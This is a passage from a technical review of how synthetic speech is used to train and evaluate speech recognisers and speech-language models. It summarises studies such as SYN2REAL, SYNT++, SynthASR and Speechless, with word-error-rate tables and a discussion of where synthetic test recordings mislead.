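where λ is a scaling factor. Take a recogniser with only two weights. After training on music, the human copy has the weights 0.9 and 0.2 and the synthetic copy 0.5 and 0.4, so τ is 0.4 and −0.2. If the weather copy has the weights 0.6 and 1.0 and λ is 0.5, the new weights are 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9.

Both music copies learned much the same vocabulary, so the subtraction should cancel most of what they learned about words. The remainder should mainly reflect the difference in sound.

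Su and colleagues tested this on SLURP, a collection of 16,521 spoken commands to a virtual assistant in 18 domains, such as email and cooking. They used each domain in turn as the target and the other 17 as the source. The synthetic speech came from BARK, an openly available text-to-speech (TTS) system.

| Whisper-small | Average WER, 18 domains |
|---|---|
| As released | 33.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the other 17 domains | 27.1% |
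| Then fine-tuned on synthetic speech from the target domain | 21.2% |
| Then corrected with the task vector | 19.0% |

The vector lowered the average WER by 2.1 percentage points, a relative reduction of 10.03%, but the effect varied widely between domains. The WER fell from 27.2% to 16.9% in the "general" domain but rose from 15.5% to 20.4% in the weather domain. In half of the domains, the WER rose or its relative reduction was less than 4%.

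The benefit also depended heavily on the TTS system. The team compared three systems on four of the domains:

| TTS system | Average WER without vector | With vector |
|---|---|---|
| BARK | 20.7% | 18.4% |
| SpeechT5 | 25.7% | 25.2% |
| XTTS | 17.4% | 16.9% |

Switching from BARK to XTTS helped more than adding the vector to the BARK-trained model. With XTTS, the vector improved results by only half a point, so much of its benefit with BARK may have come from correcting faults specific to BARK.

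A variant that averaged separate vectors for each of the 17 source domains worked better. It lowered the WER with BARK to 16.9%, and performance on the weather domain no longer got worse. Averaging probably cancels effects specific to a single domain.

### The scaling factor, and whether the difference carries over

Su and colleagues tried scaling factors from 0.1 to 1. Whisper-small had its lowest WER at about 0.3 to 0.5, and its WER rose again at larger values. The best value differed between recognisers, so a developer has to search for it, which requires human recordings to score each attempt. *Crossfeed* (2026), which describes audio models trained without any outside data, avoids the search by always keeping half of every change that fine-tuning makes to the original weights.

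SYN2REAL assumes that the difference between human and synthetic speech is about the same in both domains. This is plausible for a TTS system that reads every topic at the same even pace, but less so when the target domain has different rooms or microphones. The SLURP experiment tested a change of topic within one collection, which is the easier case.

The difference also depends on the TTS system. Su and colleagues compared the directions of pairs of vectors on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). Vectors made with the same system tended to be similar, but one pair from BARK and SpeechT5 scored −0.67. Using the same TTS system for both domains is therefore safer.

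In *Pseudo2Real*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied the same arithmetic to a related problem. They had recordings of people speaking English with ten African accents, and used a recogniser's own faulty transcripts as training text for the target accents. Their vector was the difference in weights between a model trained on correct transcripts and one trained on automatic transcripts of the same recordings. They computed it from five accents and applied it to the other five, then swapped the groups.

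The vector lowered Whisper-tiny's average WER from 89.3% to 57.7%. Whisper-small's average fell only from 47.2% to 45.0%, compared with 41.0% when it was trained on correct transcripts of the target accents. For Hausa speakers, Whisper-small's WER rose from 58.2% to 78.0%. The best scaling factor was usually 0.2 to 0.3, and the team could find it using only recordings from the source accents.

Lin and colleagues explain that adding weights works because models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay in a connected region of possible weights where the error is low. A moderate step from one model towards another therefore usually gives a working model. This may not be true of two models trained separately from random weights.

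### Moving a vector between collections of children's speech

Shankar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Attention Merging for low resource tasks*, tested whether the benefit of adding synthetic speech could be transferred to another model. They fine-tuned Whisper-small on 133 hours of children talking with a science tutor, once with synthetic speech added and once without, and took the difference between the two models' weights. Adding this difference to the weights of the released Whisper-small lowered its WER on a separate collection of children reading aloud from 11.4% to 9.3%.

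Vectors from ordinary alterations of the human recordings, such as changes in speed or pitch, lowered the WER to 9.5–9.7%, so most of the gain was not specific to synthetic speech. The team suspected that the subtraction does not fully remove what the models learned about the first collection, and that the vectors may have carried over some information about children's voices.

The study's results are also useful to developers who have very little human speech. After fine-tuning on one hour of human recordings, Whisper-small had a WER of 10.6% on the science lessons. Adding synthetic speech lowered this to 9.1%, and then blending some of the model's weights with those of a copy fine-tuned on adult audiobooks lowered it to 8.8%. Fine-tuning on all 133 human hours, without synthetic speech or blending, gave 9.3%.

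### SYNT++

Hu, Armandpour and colleagues (2021), in *SYNT++*, combined two earlier ideas at Apple. The first is rejection sampling, which discards synthetic clips at random but keeps the more human-like ones more often. For a clip x with text y, the chance of keeping it is

P(keep) = p_human(x, y) / ( M · p_synthetic(x, y) ),

where the two p's are the probabilities of finding such a clip in human and in synthetic speech, and M is the largest ratio between them. Nobody knows these probabilities, so the team trained a small network to estimate the chance D that a clip is human. The ratio is then D / (1 − D). A clip with D = 0.8 has a ratio of 4, one with D = 0.5 a ratio of 1, and one with D = 0.2 a ratio of 0.25. If 4 is the largest ratio, the program keeps these clips with a chance of 100%, 25% and 6%.

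The network receives five numbers, including an existing recogniser's WER on the clip and the lengths of the text and the transcript, but not the audio itself. It can therefore reduce the number of clips that are broken or unusually easy to transcribe, but it probably can't detect flat pitch. No selection method can add kinds of speech that the TTS system never produces.

The second idea concerns batch normalisation, a step inside many recognisers that rescales each internal feature:

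x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

During training, μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the current batch of clips. The recogniser also stores running averages of them to use after training. If a feature averages 2 on human speech and 6 on synthetic speech, and half the clips are synthetic, the stored mean is 4. The feature's normalised values for human speech are then too low when the recogniser is in use. Hu and colleagues filled each batch with only one kind of speech, stored separate averages for the two kinds, and discarded the synthetic averages after training.

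They tested both ideas on LibriSpeech with 960 hours of human speech and 960 of synthetic speech that repeated the same sentences.

| Training speech | WER on harder speakers, small recogniser | Large recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| Human and synthetic | 9.3% | 7.4% |
| With rejection sampling | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| With separate normalisation | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| With both | 8.5% | 6.5% |

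Adding the synthetic speech without either method made the large recogniser worse, but adding it with both rejection sampling and separate normalisation made the recogniser slightly better. Most of the gain came from separate normalisation. That method can't help when all the training speech is synthetic, because there are no averages from human speech to store. In that case, rejection sampling alone lowered the large recogniser's WER from 18.2% to 17.2%, still far above the 6.9% with human speech.

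Whisper and most language models instead use layer normalisation, which computes averages from each input and stores none, so keeping separate stored averages can't help these models.

### Training in stages

Amazon wanted its voice assistant to recognise medicine names, for which it had no training recordings. Fazel, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *SynthASR*, started from a recogniser trained on 50,000 hours of requests spoken by people. They combined 150 sentence templates with 600 medicine names and had a TTS system read the resulting sentences in 500 voices, which gave 5,000 hours of speech. They then trained the recogniser in four stages. The table gives the WER on human speech as a percentage of the original recogniser's.

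| Stage | Training speech | General requests | Medicine names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recogniser | Human | 100 | 100 |
| 1. Encoder frozen | 95% human, 5% synthetic | 101.3 | 21.1 |
| 2. All layers | 98% human, 2% synthetic | 101.0 | 13.7 |
| 3. With elastic penalty | Human | 100.9 | 21.5 |
| 4. Without penalty | Human | 99.7 | 34.6 |

Freezing the encoder in the first stage means that the synthetic speech can teach the rest of the network new words without changing how the recogniser processes sound. The elastic penalty in the third stage is an extra term in the loss,

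λ · Σ (θ_previous − θ_current)²,

which makes large changes to the weights expensive. A weight that moves by 0.2 costs four times as much as one that moves by 0.1. Its purpose here was to keep the medicine names in the model while the human speech repaired the general performance.

The last two stages reduced errors on general requests by only about 1% but multiplied errors on medicine names by 2.5. That may suit a company whose customers mostly ask for other things, but a pharmacy would do better to stop after the second stage.

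Fazel and colleagues also trained recognisers on half of LibriSpeech and added synthetic speech made from the transcripts of the other half. On the harder speakers, the synthetic speech improved recognition about a third as much as the human recordings of that other half did, which matches the 2021 result from Aachen.

### Rewarding whole transcripts

Kumar and colleagues think ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a recogniser to predict each piece of a transcript in turn, suits synthetic speech poorly. If a clip contains a glitch, the recogniser is still trained to produce the transcript's word at that point, so it learns to write words that the audio doesn't support.

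For their bank calls they used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition* (2025) had already applied to recognisers. For each clip, the recogniser writes four different transcripts, and each earns a reward r of 1 minus its WER. A program then compares each reward with the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

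If the four transcripts have WERs of 0%, 10%, 10% and 20%, their values of A are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first transcript more likely and the last one less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

The team compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same calls.

| Training method | WER after 54 hours of human calls | After 54 hours of synthetic calls |
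|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10.3% | 36.7% |
| GRPO | 10.8% | 22.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then GRPO | 9.5% | 20.2% |

With both methods in turn, the WER ratio was 2.1, compared with 3.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. Nearly all of the gain came from insertions, which fell from 24.8 to 8.6 per 100 spoken words. After ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic speech, the recogniser sometimes added tens or even hundreds of text pieces to a short sentence. Its confidence stayed high after the last spoken word, whereas after GRPO it dropped sharply at that point. GRPO directly penalises transcripts that run on too long, because they have a very high WER.

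GRPO changed the recogniser's internal layers much less than ordinary fine-tuning did. It seems to have taught the recogniser more about when to stop transcribing than about how bank calls sound. This would also explain why GRPO improved results so little on human calls, where ordinary fine-tuning had left few insertions to remove. GRPO may help less with a recogniser that rarely adds words that weren't spoken.

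### Training on text without audio

If synthetic speech mainly teaches a recogniser new words, a developer might not need audio. One method uses textograms, which represent text in a form that a recogniser can accept in place of a spectrogram. Each letter becomes a column of zeros with a single 1 in the row for that letter. The column is repeated several times, much as a spoken sound spans several columns of a spectrogram. With four repetitions, "play" takes 16 columns. The recogniser has separate inputs for sound and text, and the unused one is set to zero.

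D'Alterio, Hensel and Awwad Shiekh Hasan (2023), in *Can Unpaired Textual Data Replace Synthetic Speech in ASR Model Adaptation?*, compared textograms with synthetic speech at Amazon. They adapted a recogniser trained on 120,000 hours of German voice-assistant requests to several new uses. The table shows the relative reduction in WER on human speech.

| New use | Text only | Synthetic speech | Human speech |
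|---|---|---|---|
| Commands for a new feature | 86.6% | 89.9% | – |
| Names of World Cup players | 27.3% | 40.8% | – |
| Music requests it had got wrong | 14.8% | 18.4% | 39.6% |
| Common Voice | 14.0% | 26.9% | 55.3% |

Synthetic speech always worked better than text, though for the simple commands the difference was too small to justify much expense. On the two tasks that also had human recordings, synthetic speech gave a little under half the improvement that human speech gave. Mixing text and synthetic speech worked slightly better than synthetic speech alone.

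Adapting the recogniser with text had one advantage over adapting it with synthetic speech. When a speaker mispronounced the song title "Despacito", the recogniser adapted with text got the title right, while the one adapted with synthetic speech wrote "das pasito". Adapting with text had made the title more likely regardless of how it sounded.

The quality of the TTS system hardly mattered. An older system that joins recorded fragments reduced errors on stadium names by 86.4%, against 86.7% for a modern one. In the SLURP results, by contrast, the choice of TTS system made a large difference. But Amazon's recogniser had already been trained on 120,000 hours of speech, and a recogniser that lacks only a few names can learn them from almost any clear voice.

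Both kinds of training depended on data replay, mixing old training recordings into every batch. When the team trained on the text for the new feature without replay, the WER on general requests rose to almost five times its previous value, and to 15 times when they also froze the encoder. Fazel and colleagues had found freezing essential, but they kept 95% human speech in each batch.

Amazon's comparison covers only one way of using text. *Text-only Domain Adaptation Using Unified Speech-text Representation In Transducer* (2023) describes a recogniser with an extra text encoder, which developers remove after training. Adapting the recogniser from audiobooks to the SPGISpeech collection lowered its WER by a relative 44%, more than either synthetic speech or textograms did.

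### Text for recognisers built on language models

In a recogniser that contains a language model, the language model usually receives its input from a projector, a small network that converts sound features into a form the language model accepts. The language model can also read text directly, so it can be fine-tuned without audio. According to *No Audio, No Transcripts, No Problem* (2026), fine-tuning on text alone disrupts the match between the projector and the language model, and the recogniser loses its ability to use speech.

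Newer methods imitate the projector's output. *Refining Pseudo-Audio Prompts with Speech-Text Alignment for Text-Only Domain Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes methods that synthesise speech and feed it through the recogniser from methods that alter the language model's representation of the text. *Text-only adaptation in LLM-based ASR through text denoising* (2026) uses a simpler method, training the language model to restore deliberately corrupted text. Each batch also contains human speech from the source domain, which preserves the model's link to sound.

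All of these methods need text that resembles what people will say. *No Audio, No Transcripts, No Problem* generates spoken-style transcripts from ordinary documents about the new subject. *A Domain Adaptation Framework for Speech Recognition Systems with Only Synthetic data* (2025) doesn't need documents. A language model writes sentences about a subject such as music, a TTS system reads them aloud, and an already trained recogniser learns from the resulting speech.

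### How much human speech each method needs

Layer-wise pooling, which Labrak and colleagues tried on bank calls, still used at least 10% of the human calls. Most of the methods above use no transcribed human speech from the target domain, but they rely on human speech from other sources:

| Method | Human speech from elsewhere | Human training speech from the target |
|---|---|---|
| SYN2REAL | Transcribed recordings from 17 other domains | None |
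| Pseudo2Real | Transcribed recordings of five other accents | Recordings without transcripts |
| Vector for children's speech | 133 hours of other children | None |
| SYNT++ | None | 100 or 960 hours |
| SynthASR | 50,000 hours of general requests | None |
| GRPO on bank calls | 960 hours of audiobooks | None, but the text came from human calls |
| Textograms | 120,000 hours of general requests | None |

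The table leaves out test recordings and the speech that the TTS systems and released models such as Whisper were already trained on. Fazel and colleagues collected eight hours of people saying medicine names to test whether their training had worked, and the SLURP team would not have noticed without human recordings that its vector made performance worse in the weather domain.

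## Speech-language models trained on synthesised speech

Recordings of people asking questions and getting good answers are scarce, so developers synthesise much of the training material for speech-language models from text. In published experiments, this material greatly improved the models' answers to spoken questions, apparently by linking speech to knowledge the models had learned from text. There is much less evidence on how well such models answer human speakers, because many of the test questions were also synthetic.

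### Two designs

One design uses a projector to connect an audio encoder, often from a speech recogniser such as Whisper, to a text language model, which answers in text. The bank-call recogniser that Labrak and colleagues examined layer by layer has this design, although it only transcribes speech.

The other design treats speech like another written language. A tokeniser, much like VALL-E's codec, replaces short pieces of sound with numbers from a fixed list, so a word might become 7, 200, 3. The language model learns to predict these numbers, called speech tokens or discrete units, alongside text.

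Many developers build the list of speech units with HuBERT, a network that learns from speech without transcripts. Software groups HuBERT's vectors into clusters of similar sounds, and each cluster becomes one unit. For *Scaling Speech-Text Pre-training with Synthetic Interleaved Data*, Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024) instead inserted a list of 16,384 entries into Whisper's encoder and trained Whisper to transcribe speech through it, so their tokens keep mainly the information needed for recognition. At 12.5 tokens per second, this version of Whisper had a WER of 4.9% on LibriSpeech's harder speakers, compared with 3.8% at 50 per second. They still chose the lower rate because the language model learned better from shorter sequences.

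### Voicing written instructions

Developers usually start from a text language model and train it further in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge amount of material how speech and text correspond. In fine-tuning, it learns from example conversations how to respond to a user.

Synthetic speech is an obvious choice for fine-tuning. Users of a voice assistant ask questions and give commands, but collections made for training recognisers contain mostly statements (Dao, Vu and colleagues, 2025, *Speechless*). Written questions and answers are plentiful, and a text-to-speech (TTS) system can read them aloud. Some need editing first. Zeng's team had GPT-4 shorten the answers in a collection of written dialogues and remove anything that can't be read aloud, then used a TTS system to voice them, producing 90,000 spoken exchanges.

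Pre-training needs far more material, and synthesising a whole text collection is a poor way to get it. Speech takes many more tokens than the same words in writing, and producing the audio is expensive. Training on speech alone also gives a model no direct way to connect speech with what it has already learned from text.

### Interleaving speech and text

Interleaved training addresses the last problem by switching between speech and text within a passage. A training example might begin with the text "The ship left the harbour", continue with speech tokens for "at dawn and headed north", and end with the text "towards the island". To predict the final text, the model has to use the meaning of the speech tokens.

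Zeng and colleagues chose the spoken stretches at random, averaging ten words each, until 30% of the text was spoken. Shares between 20% and 40% worked well, and the results were much worse outside that range.

Developers can also interleave human recordings with text, but software must first transcribe the recordings and work out when each word or sentence begins and ends. *Data-Centric Lessons to Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (Udandarao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at Apple with more than 10 million hours of raw audio from the web. Cutting the recordings into pieces of about 5 seconds instead of 19 raised the model's average accuracy on spoken multiple-choice questions from 37.6% to 40.7%, where guessing would give 25%. Shorter pieces mean more switches between speech and text, and strictly alternating between the two worked slightly better than choosing one at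 random for each piece.

### Speech tokens without audio

If a language model receives only speech tokens, its training text doesn't have to be converted to audio. Zeng's team trained a separate text-to-token model to generate speech tokens directly from text. They trained it on about 138,000 hours of transcribed recordings, plus 21,000 hours of short and incomplete phrases read by a TTS system.

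The text-to-token model generated 25,000 tokens per second on a single chip, or 33 minutes of speech every second. The team used it to make 600 billion tokens of interleaved English and Chinese. Roughly 370 billion of these were speech tokens, equivalent to about 8 million hours. The same training mixture included 700,000 hours of untranscribed human speech.

To check the tokens, the researchers converted some of them to audio and transcribed it with Whisper. The word error rate was 3.2% on ordinary test sentences but 11.6% on the English interleaved data. They attribute the higher rate mainly to web text that is hard to pronounce.

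The interleaved data made a large difference to a 9-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often the model gave correct written answers to spoken questions.

| Interleaved tokens in pre-training | Web Questions | Llama Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 100 billion | 25.4% | 60.0% | 26.9% |
| 200 billion | 29.7% | 63.0% | 31.3% |
| 600 billion | 32.2% | 64.7% | 39.1% |

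The runs with more interleaved data also trained for longer, so the table overstates the effect of the data itself. But the model trained without interleaved data still saw about 400 billion tokens of other material, including transcribed speech, and could answer hardly any questions.

Removing the untranscribed human speech mattered much less. In a smaller model, accuracy on Llama Questions fell from 42.7% to 38.3%, while the other two scores changed by 0.3 points or less. This doesn't show that such models hardly need human speech, because the smaller model still had 90,000 hours of transcribed recordings for learning recognition. The team had also synthesised the spoken questions for Web Questions and TriviaQA, so those two tests couldn't reveal a weakness with human voices.

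### Speechless

Dao and colleagues used a similar method for Vietnamese, which has weaker TTS systems than English. Their training has three stages:

1. Train a tokeniser that converts the output of Whisper's encoder into tokens.
2. Train a model called Speechless to write, from text alone, the tokens that Whisper's encoder and the tokeniser would produce if someone read the text aloud.
3. Use Speechless to convert written instructions into tokens, and fine-tune a language model on them.

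When a person speaks to the finished system, the tokens come from Whisper's encoder and the tokeniser rather than from Speechless. Only the third stage works without audio; the first two used about a million recorded utterances in Vietnamese and English.

The method relies on both sources producing similar tokens. To compare them, the team passed each kind to Whisper's decoder and measured the WER of the resulting text:

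| Input to Whisper's decoder | LibriSpeech, clean | Common Voice, English | Common Voice, Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speech, not converted to tokens | 2.9% | 6.0% | 25.4% |
| Tokens from human speech | 6.7% | 7.3% | 36.5% |
| Tokens from text | 4.7% | 8.0% | 5.9% |

For Vietnamese, the tokens from text were far cleaner than those from volunteers' recordings. A language model that trains on tokens from text and then receives tokens from recordings faces a synthetic-to-real gap, even though its training involved no synthetic audio. Dao and colleagues report that training the tokeniser mostly on clean speech made it more sensitive to noise.

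The finished model's scores fit this explanation. On VoiceBench, a collection of English tests, Speechless scored 3.86 out of 5 on questions read aloud by a TTS system, while LLaMA-Omni, a model trained on spoken instructions, scored 3.70. On a test with human recordings, Speechless scored 2.51 and LLaMA-Omni 3.46. The two tests use different questions, so the voices may not explain the whole difference. But all eight systems in the comparison scored lower on the human test, and Speechless dropped the most.

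A cascade of Whisper and a text model did much better than Speechless on both tests, scoring 4.55 and 4.02. The text model in a cascade receives ordinary text, which it has already learned to use. Training on speech tokens can also weaken a model's command of text. On MMLU, a written exam in many subjects, the Speechless model scored 62.3%, down from 69.4% before it learned to accept speech. The team tested spoken questions only in English, so they have not yet shown a benefit for people who speak Vietnamese to the assistant.

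### Human speech, one synthetic voice, or both

Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, compared human and synthetic speech as pre-training data. They used 84,000 hours of human speech, including audiobooks and recorded talks, and 30,000 hours of simple stories synthesised in a single voice. They trained three versions of a small text model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for the same number of steps, using the human speech for one, the synthetic stories for another and both for the third. All three used HuBERT units and interleaved speech with text.

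The team then played each model the beginning of a story and checked which of two endings it gave a higher probability. In the harder test, both endings fit the topic but only one makes sense. In the easier test, the wrong ending comes from a story about something else. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The original recordings for both tests were synthetic and used the same voice as the training stories, so the team made a second set with four other voices.

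| Training speech | Loss on human speech | Harder test, training voice | Harder test, other voices | Easier test, training voice | Easier test, other voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.96 | 54.9% | 52.7% | 72.2% | 78.9% |
| Synthetic, one voice | 3.45 | 61.3% | 54.8% | 81.2% | 72.4% |
| Both | 1.98 | 59.8% | 54.9% | 81.5% | 81.7% |

The first column gives the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the next speech unit in a human recording. A loss of 1.96 represents about as much uncertainty as a choice among 7 equally likely units, since e^1.96 ≈ 7.1. A loss of 3.45 corresponds to about 31 units. By this measure, the synthetic-only model predicted human speech very poorly.

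The model trained with synthesised speech had the best score on the harder story test in its own training voice. On the easier test in that voice, it beat the model trained only on human speech by 9 points. When other voices read the same stories, it scored almost 7 points lower than the human-only model. The human-only model did better with these voices than with the original one, so they were not simply harder to understand.

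A developer who used one TTS voice for both training and testing could therefore conclude that human recordings are unnecessary. Discrete units do not remove this risk. Earlier research found that they contain little information about the speaker, but Maimon and colleagues warn that testing with a single familiar voice can still be misleading.

The voice explains only part of the synthetic-only model's advantage. On the harder test, that model still led the human-only model by 2 points with other voices, perhaps because it had trained on stories. Training on both kinds of speech combined most of the advantages of each. It gave the best score on the easier test with other voices and raised the loss on human speech by only 0.02.

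The four other voices came from Kokoro, another TTS system, so this test was also synthetic. It measures how well the models handle a change from one synthetic voice to another, but not how well they would follow a story told by a person. The loss is the only column that uses human speech, most of it from audiobooks.

In an earlier experiment from this group, *Slamming* (Maimon, Elmakies and Adi, 2025) trained speech-language models on a single graphics card in one day. Adding synthetic stories raised the accuracy of the Qwen model on the easier story test from 71.1% to 78.0%, while adding more varied human speech slightly lowered it, to 70.7%. The stories and the test probably shared a voice here too, which may account for part of the gain.

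### Different benefits from human and synthetic speech

Mixing synthetic and real data also worked best in *Is Synthetic Data Truly Effective for Training Speech Language Models?* (Mizumoto, Kojima and colleagues, 2025), a study of speech recognition and translation. The study found that synthetic data alone could make a speech-language model worse, while combining it with real data could improve the model. The synthetic data included automatic transcripts of human speech as well as TTS audio, so the finding is not only about artificial voices.

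When Kumar and colleagues added five hours of human bank calls to 25 hours of synthetic ones, the word error rate fell from 22.1% to 14.6%.

In question answering, synthetic speech can supply topics that people rarely discuss in recordings. Udandarao and colleagues found that their web audio, mostly podcasts, interviews and talk shows, was largely about entertainment, sport, religion and social life, with little on science, health or finance. They made two synthetic collections from web pages rich in facts, one with 4.6 million hours of passages and the other with 0.9 million hours of questions and answers. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on different mixtures.

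| Speech in pre-training | Web Questions | TriviaQA | Llama Questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web audio only | 42.7% | 32.2% | 47.3% | 40.7% |
| 47% synthetic passages | 43.4% | 29.2% | 52.0% | 41.5% |
| 34% synthetic questions and answers | 42.7% | 34.7% | 66.3% | 47.9% |
| 41% synthetic, both kinds | 43.8% | 31.5% | 51.0% | 42.1% |
| 60% synthetic, both kinds | 43.3% | 31.7% | 49.3% | 41.4% |

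The best mixture raised the average by 7 points, but nearly all of that came from Llama Questions, where the score rose by 19 points. The Web Questions score did not change. The team suspects that training on questions and answers helped because the tests have the same format. They also searched the synthetic text for leaked test questions. Up to 8% of Llama Questions overlapped with it, but removing those questions made little difference.

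Training on synthetic speech also seems to have made the model treat spoken questions more like written ones. The researchers gave the model the same question in both forms and measured how much its predictions differed, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is lower when the predictions are more alike. The average was 3.20 for a model trained on long pieces of web audio, 2.21 with short pieces, and 1.47 with short pieces and synthetic speech.

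### Emotion

One reason to build a speech-language model instead of a cascade is that it can use the speaker's tone of voice. Synthetic speech may be especially poor for training this ability. *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, the March 2026 study mentioned earlier, tested synthetic speech with Emotion2vec, a network for recognising emotions.

The researchers transcribed three collections of human recordings and had speech generators read the transcripts with the intended emotions. Four annotators discarded clips in which the emotion was unclear. The researchers then trained one classifier on human speech and another on synthetic speech, and tested each on both kinds. The study used four emotions from the IEMOCAP collection and more from each of the other two.

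| Classifier trained on | Human IEMOCAP | Human RAVDESS | Human TESS | Synthetic IEMOCAP | Synthetic TESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speech | 71.3% | 77.9% | 99.6% | 49.6% | 15.3% |
| Synthetic speech | 55.7% | 22.1% | 15.0% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

Each classifier did well on the kind of speech it was trained on and badly on the other. On TESS, which has seven emotions, both scored close to the 14% that guessing would give. The classifier trained on synthetic speech recognised every neutral human clip in TESS and almost none of the others.

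Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers had not trained on either set, did not fail in this way. It scored slightly higher on synthetic speech than on human speech, with 72.0% against 65.1% on IEMOCAP and 26.5% against 22.1% on TESS. Discarding the unclear synthetic clips may have made the synthetic tests easier.

To find the source of the problem, the researchers went through the stages of a TTS system called CosyVoice 2. It predicts speech tokens from text, turns the tokens into a spectrogram, and turns the spectrogram into sound. They started from human recordings at different stages and measured how often Emotion2vec recognised the emotion:

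| Starting point | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untouched human recording | 83.9% |
| Spectrogram of the recording | 82.4% |
| Speech tokens of the recording | 84.1% |
| Text only | 34.6% |

In the last two rows, the system also received the original recording as a sample of the voice, but accuracy still fell sharply when the system had to predict the tokens from text. Accuracy rose only to about 50% when annotators removed clips with unclear emotion. The later stages lowered accuracy only slightly.

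This matters for training without audio because methods like those of Zeng and Dao keep the token-prediction stage and drop only the later ones, so the tokens they produce may lack the same emotional cues. Neither team tested this, and their tokenisers differ from the one in CosyVoice 2.

*On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* also found that speech-language models rely more on words than on tone. Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o Audio averaged 73.3% on two collections in which the words usually reveal the emotion, but 19.6% on TESS and CREMA-D, in which actors read the same sentences with different emotions. Prompting the models to use tone did not help. Training on flat synthetic readings of emotional text could plausibly encourage this weakness, though the study does not trace it to synthetic training speech.

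Training a classifier on both human and synthetic speech worked only for combinations of dataset and speech source that were in its training set. The classifier averaged 73% on human speech and 89% on synthetic speech like that in its training set. It scored 49% on CREMA-D sentences from speech generators that were not in its training set and only 33% on those from generators that were, although the training set also included human recordings of CREMA-D.

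The researchers then tried adversarial training. They trained a second network to predict from the classifier's internal features whether a clip was synthetic, or which system had made it, and the classifier learned to hide this information. Accuracy on CREMA-D from familiar generators rose from 33% to between 41% and 51%, but there was no clear gain for unfamiliar generators. These results are more mixed than the researchers' conclusion that adversarial training did not improve generalisation.

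### Models from 2026 and human speakers

Several recent models were trained mostly on synthetic speech. *The Silent Thought* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAIR, a model that can listen and speak at the same time. It was trained on about 600,000 hours of synthetic speech and 20,000 hours of human speech with background noise, so human recordings made up about 3% of the total.

*Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why developers include human recordings. Its human clips are shorter than its synthetic conversations and contain less knowledge, but they add real channel effects, background noise and variation between speakers.

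Developers can also combine human and synthetic speech within a conversation. *RelayS2S* (2026) describes a model trained on 2,133 hours of fully synthetic dialogue, with city noise added at SNRs from 0 to 20 dB, and on other dialogues that pair human recordings with synthetic replies. These mixed dialogues give the model human speech as input without anyone having to record the assistant's answers.

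These figures describe the models' training data, but not how much the synthetic speech reduced their accuracy. Measuring that would require a replacement experiment with spoken questions, and none of the question-answering studies described here included one.

Testing with human recordings alone can also leave the cause of an error unclear. *Do What I Say* (2026) compares written instructions with spoken ones that people recorded. For tasks with written output, models consistently did better with the written instructions. One model, Phi, had a WER above 100% on transcription when the instruction was spoken. It may have had trouble with spoken instructions in general, whether human or synthetic.

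Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *VoxMind*. They fine-tuned a speech-language model to use software tools, such as search, in response to spoken requests. CosyVoice 2 synthesised all 470 hours of the training speech, in more than 600 voices. The researchers tested the model on human recordings and synthetic versions of the same 150 requests. Both of its accuracy scores were lower on the human recordings (86.0% and 60.7%) than on the synthetic ones (93.3% and 67.3%).

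The model failed on 10 or 11 more requests when a person spoke them. With only 150 requests, some of that difference could be chance. Part of it may also arise because clear synthetic recordings are easier for many models, whatever speech they were trained on. Testing a version fine-tuned on human requests would help to separate this effect from that of the training speech. The same drop in that version would suggest that the human recordings are harder.

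## What synthetic test recordings reveal and hide

Developers also test speech models on synthetic speech, but the results can differ greatly from those on human speech. Whisper Large V3 had a word error rate (WER) of 3.7% on synthetic copies of children's speech and 21.7% on the children's own recordings. Other synthetic tests are harder than human speech. Synthetic recordings can usually separate a good recogniser from a much worse one, but developers need human recordings to check error rates and close comparisons.

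### Children's speech

The Whisper result comes from WildASR, the benchmark by Tay and colleagues. They used Qwen3-TTS to generate synthetic copies of their English recordings of children from the transcripts, so the words were the same. Whisper got about one word in 27 wrong on the copies but more than one in five wrong on the real recordings, so testing only on the copies would have underestimated its error rate on real children. The copies had roughly the right pitch but lacked the children's hesitations and unsteady pronunciation.

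The team gives the synthetic result only for Whisper, and the English set has just 300 clips. But Whisper is not unusually bad at children's speech, since the seven systems in the study had WERs of 18.2% to 29.4% on the human recordings. Whisper is also older than Qwen3-TTS, so it can't have learned these voices in training. Such learning could partly explain the similar gap in the Fraunhofer study, where the recogniser had trained on cloned children's voices.

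### False alarms

Synthetic recordings can also cause errors that don't occur with human recordings. Lau, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?*, call these errors false alarms. They used four text-to-speech (TTS) systems to synthesise nearly 22,000 sentences from two audiobook collections, then tested five recognisers on the audio. They counted a false alarm when a recogniser got a sentence right from the human recording but wrong from the synthetic one, and at least one other recogniser also got the synthetic one wrong.

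The average word error rate was 27% on synthetic speech and 10% on human speech. For four of the recognisers, 21% to 34% of synthetic tests were false alarms. The fifth, Vosk, had only 13%, but this is misleading because a false alarm requires a correct transcript of the human recording, and Vosk often mistranscribed the human recordings from LibriSpeech. Its false-alarm rate was 6% on LibriSpeech and 21% on the other collection.

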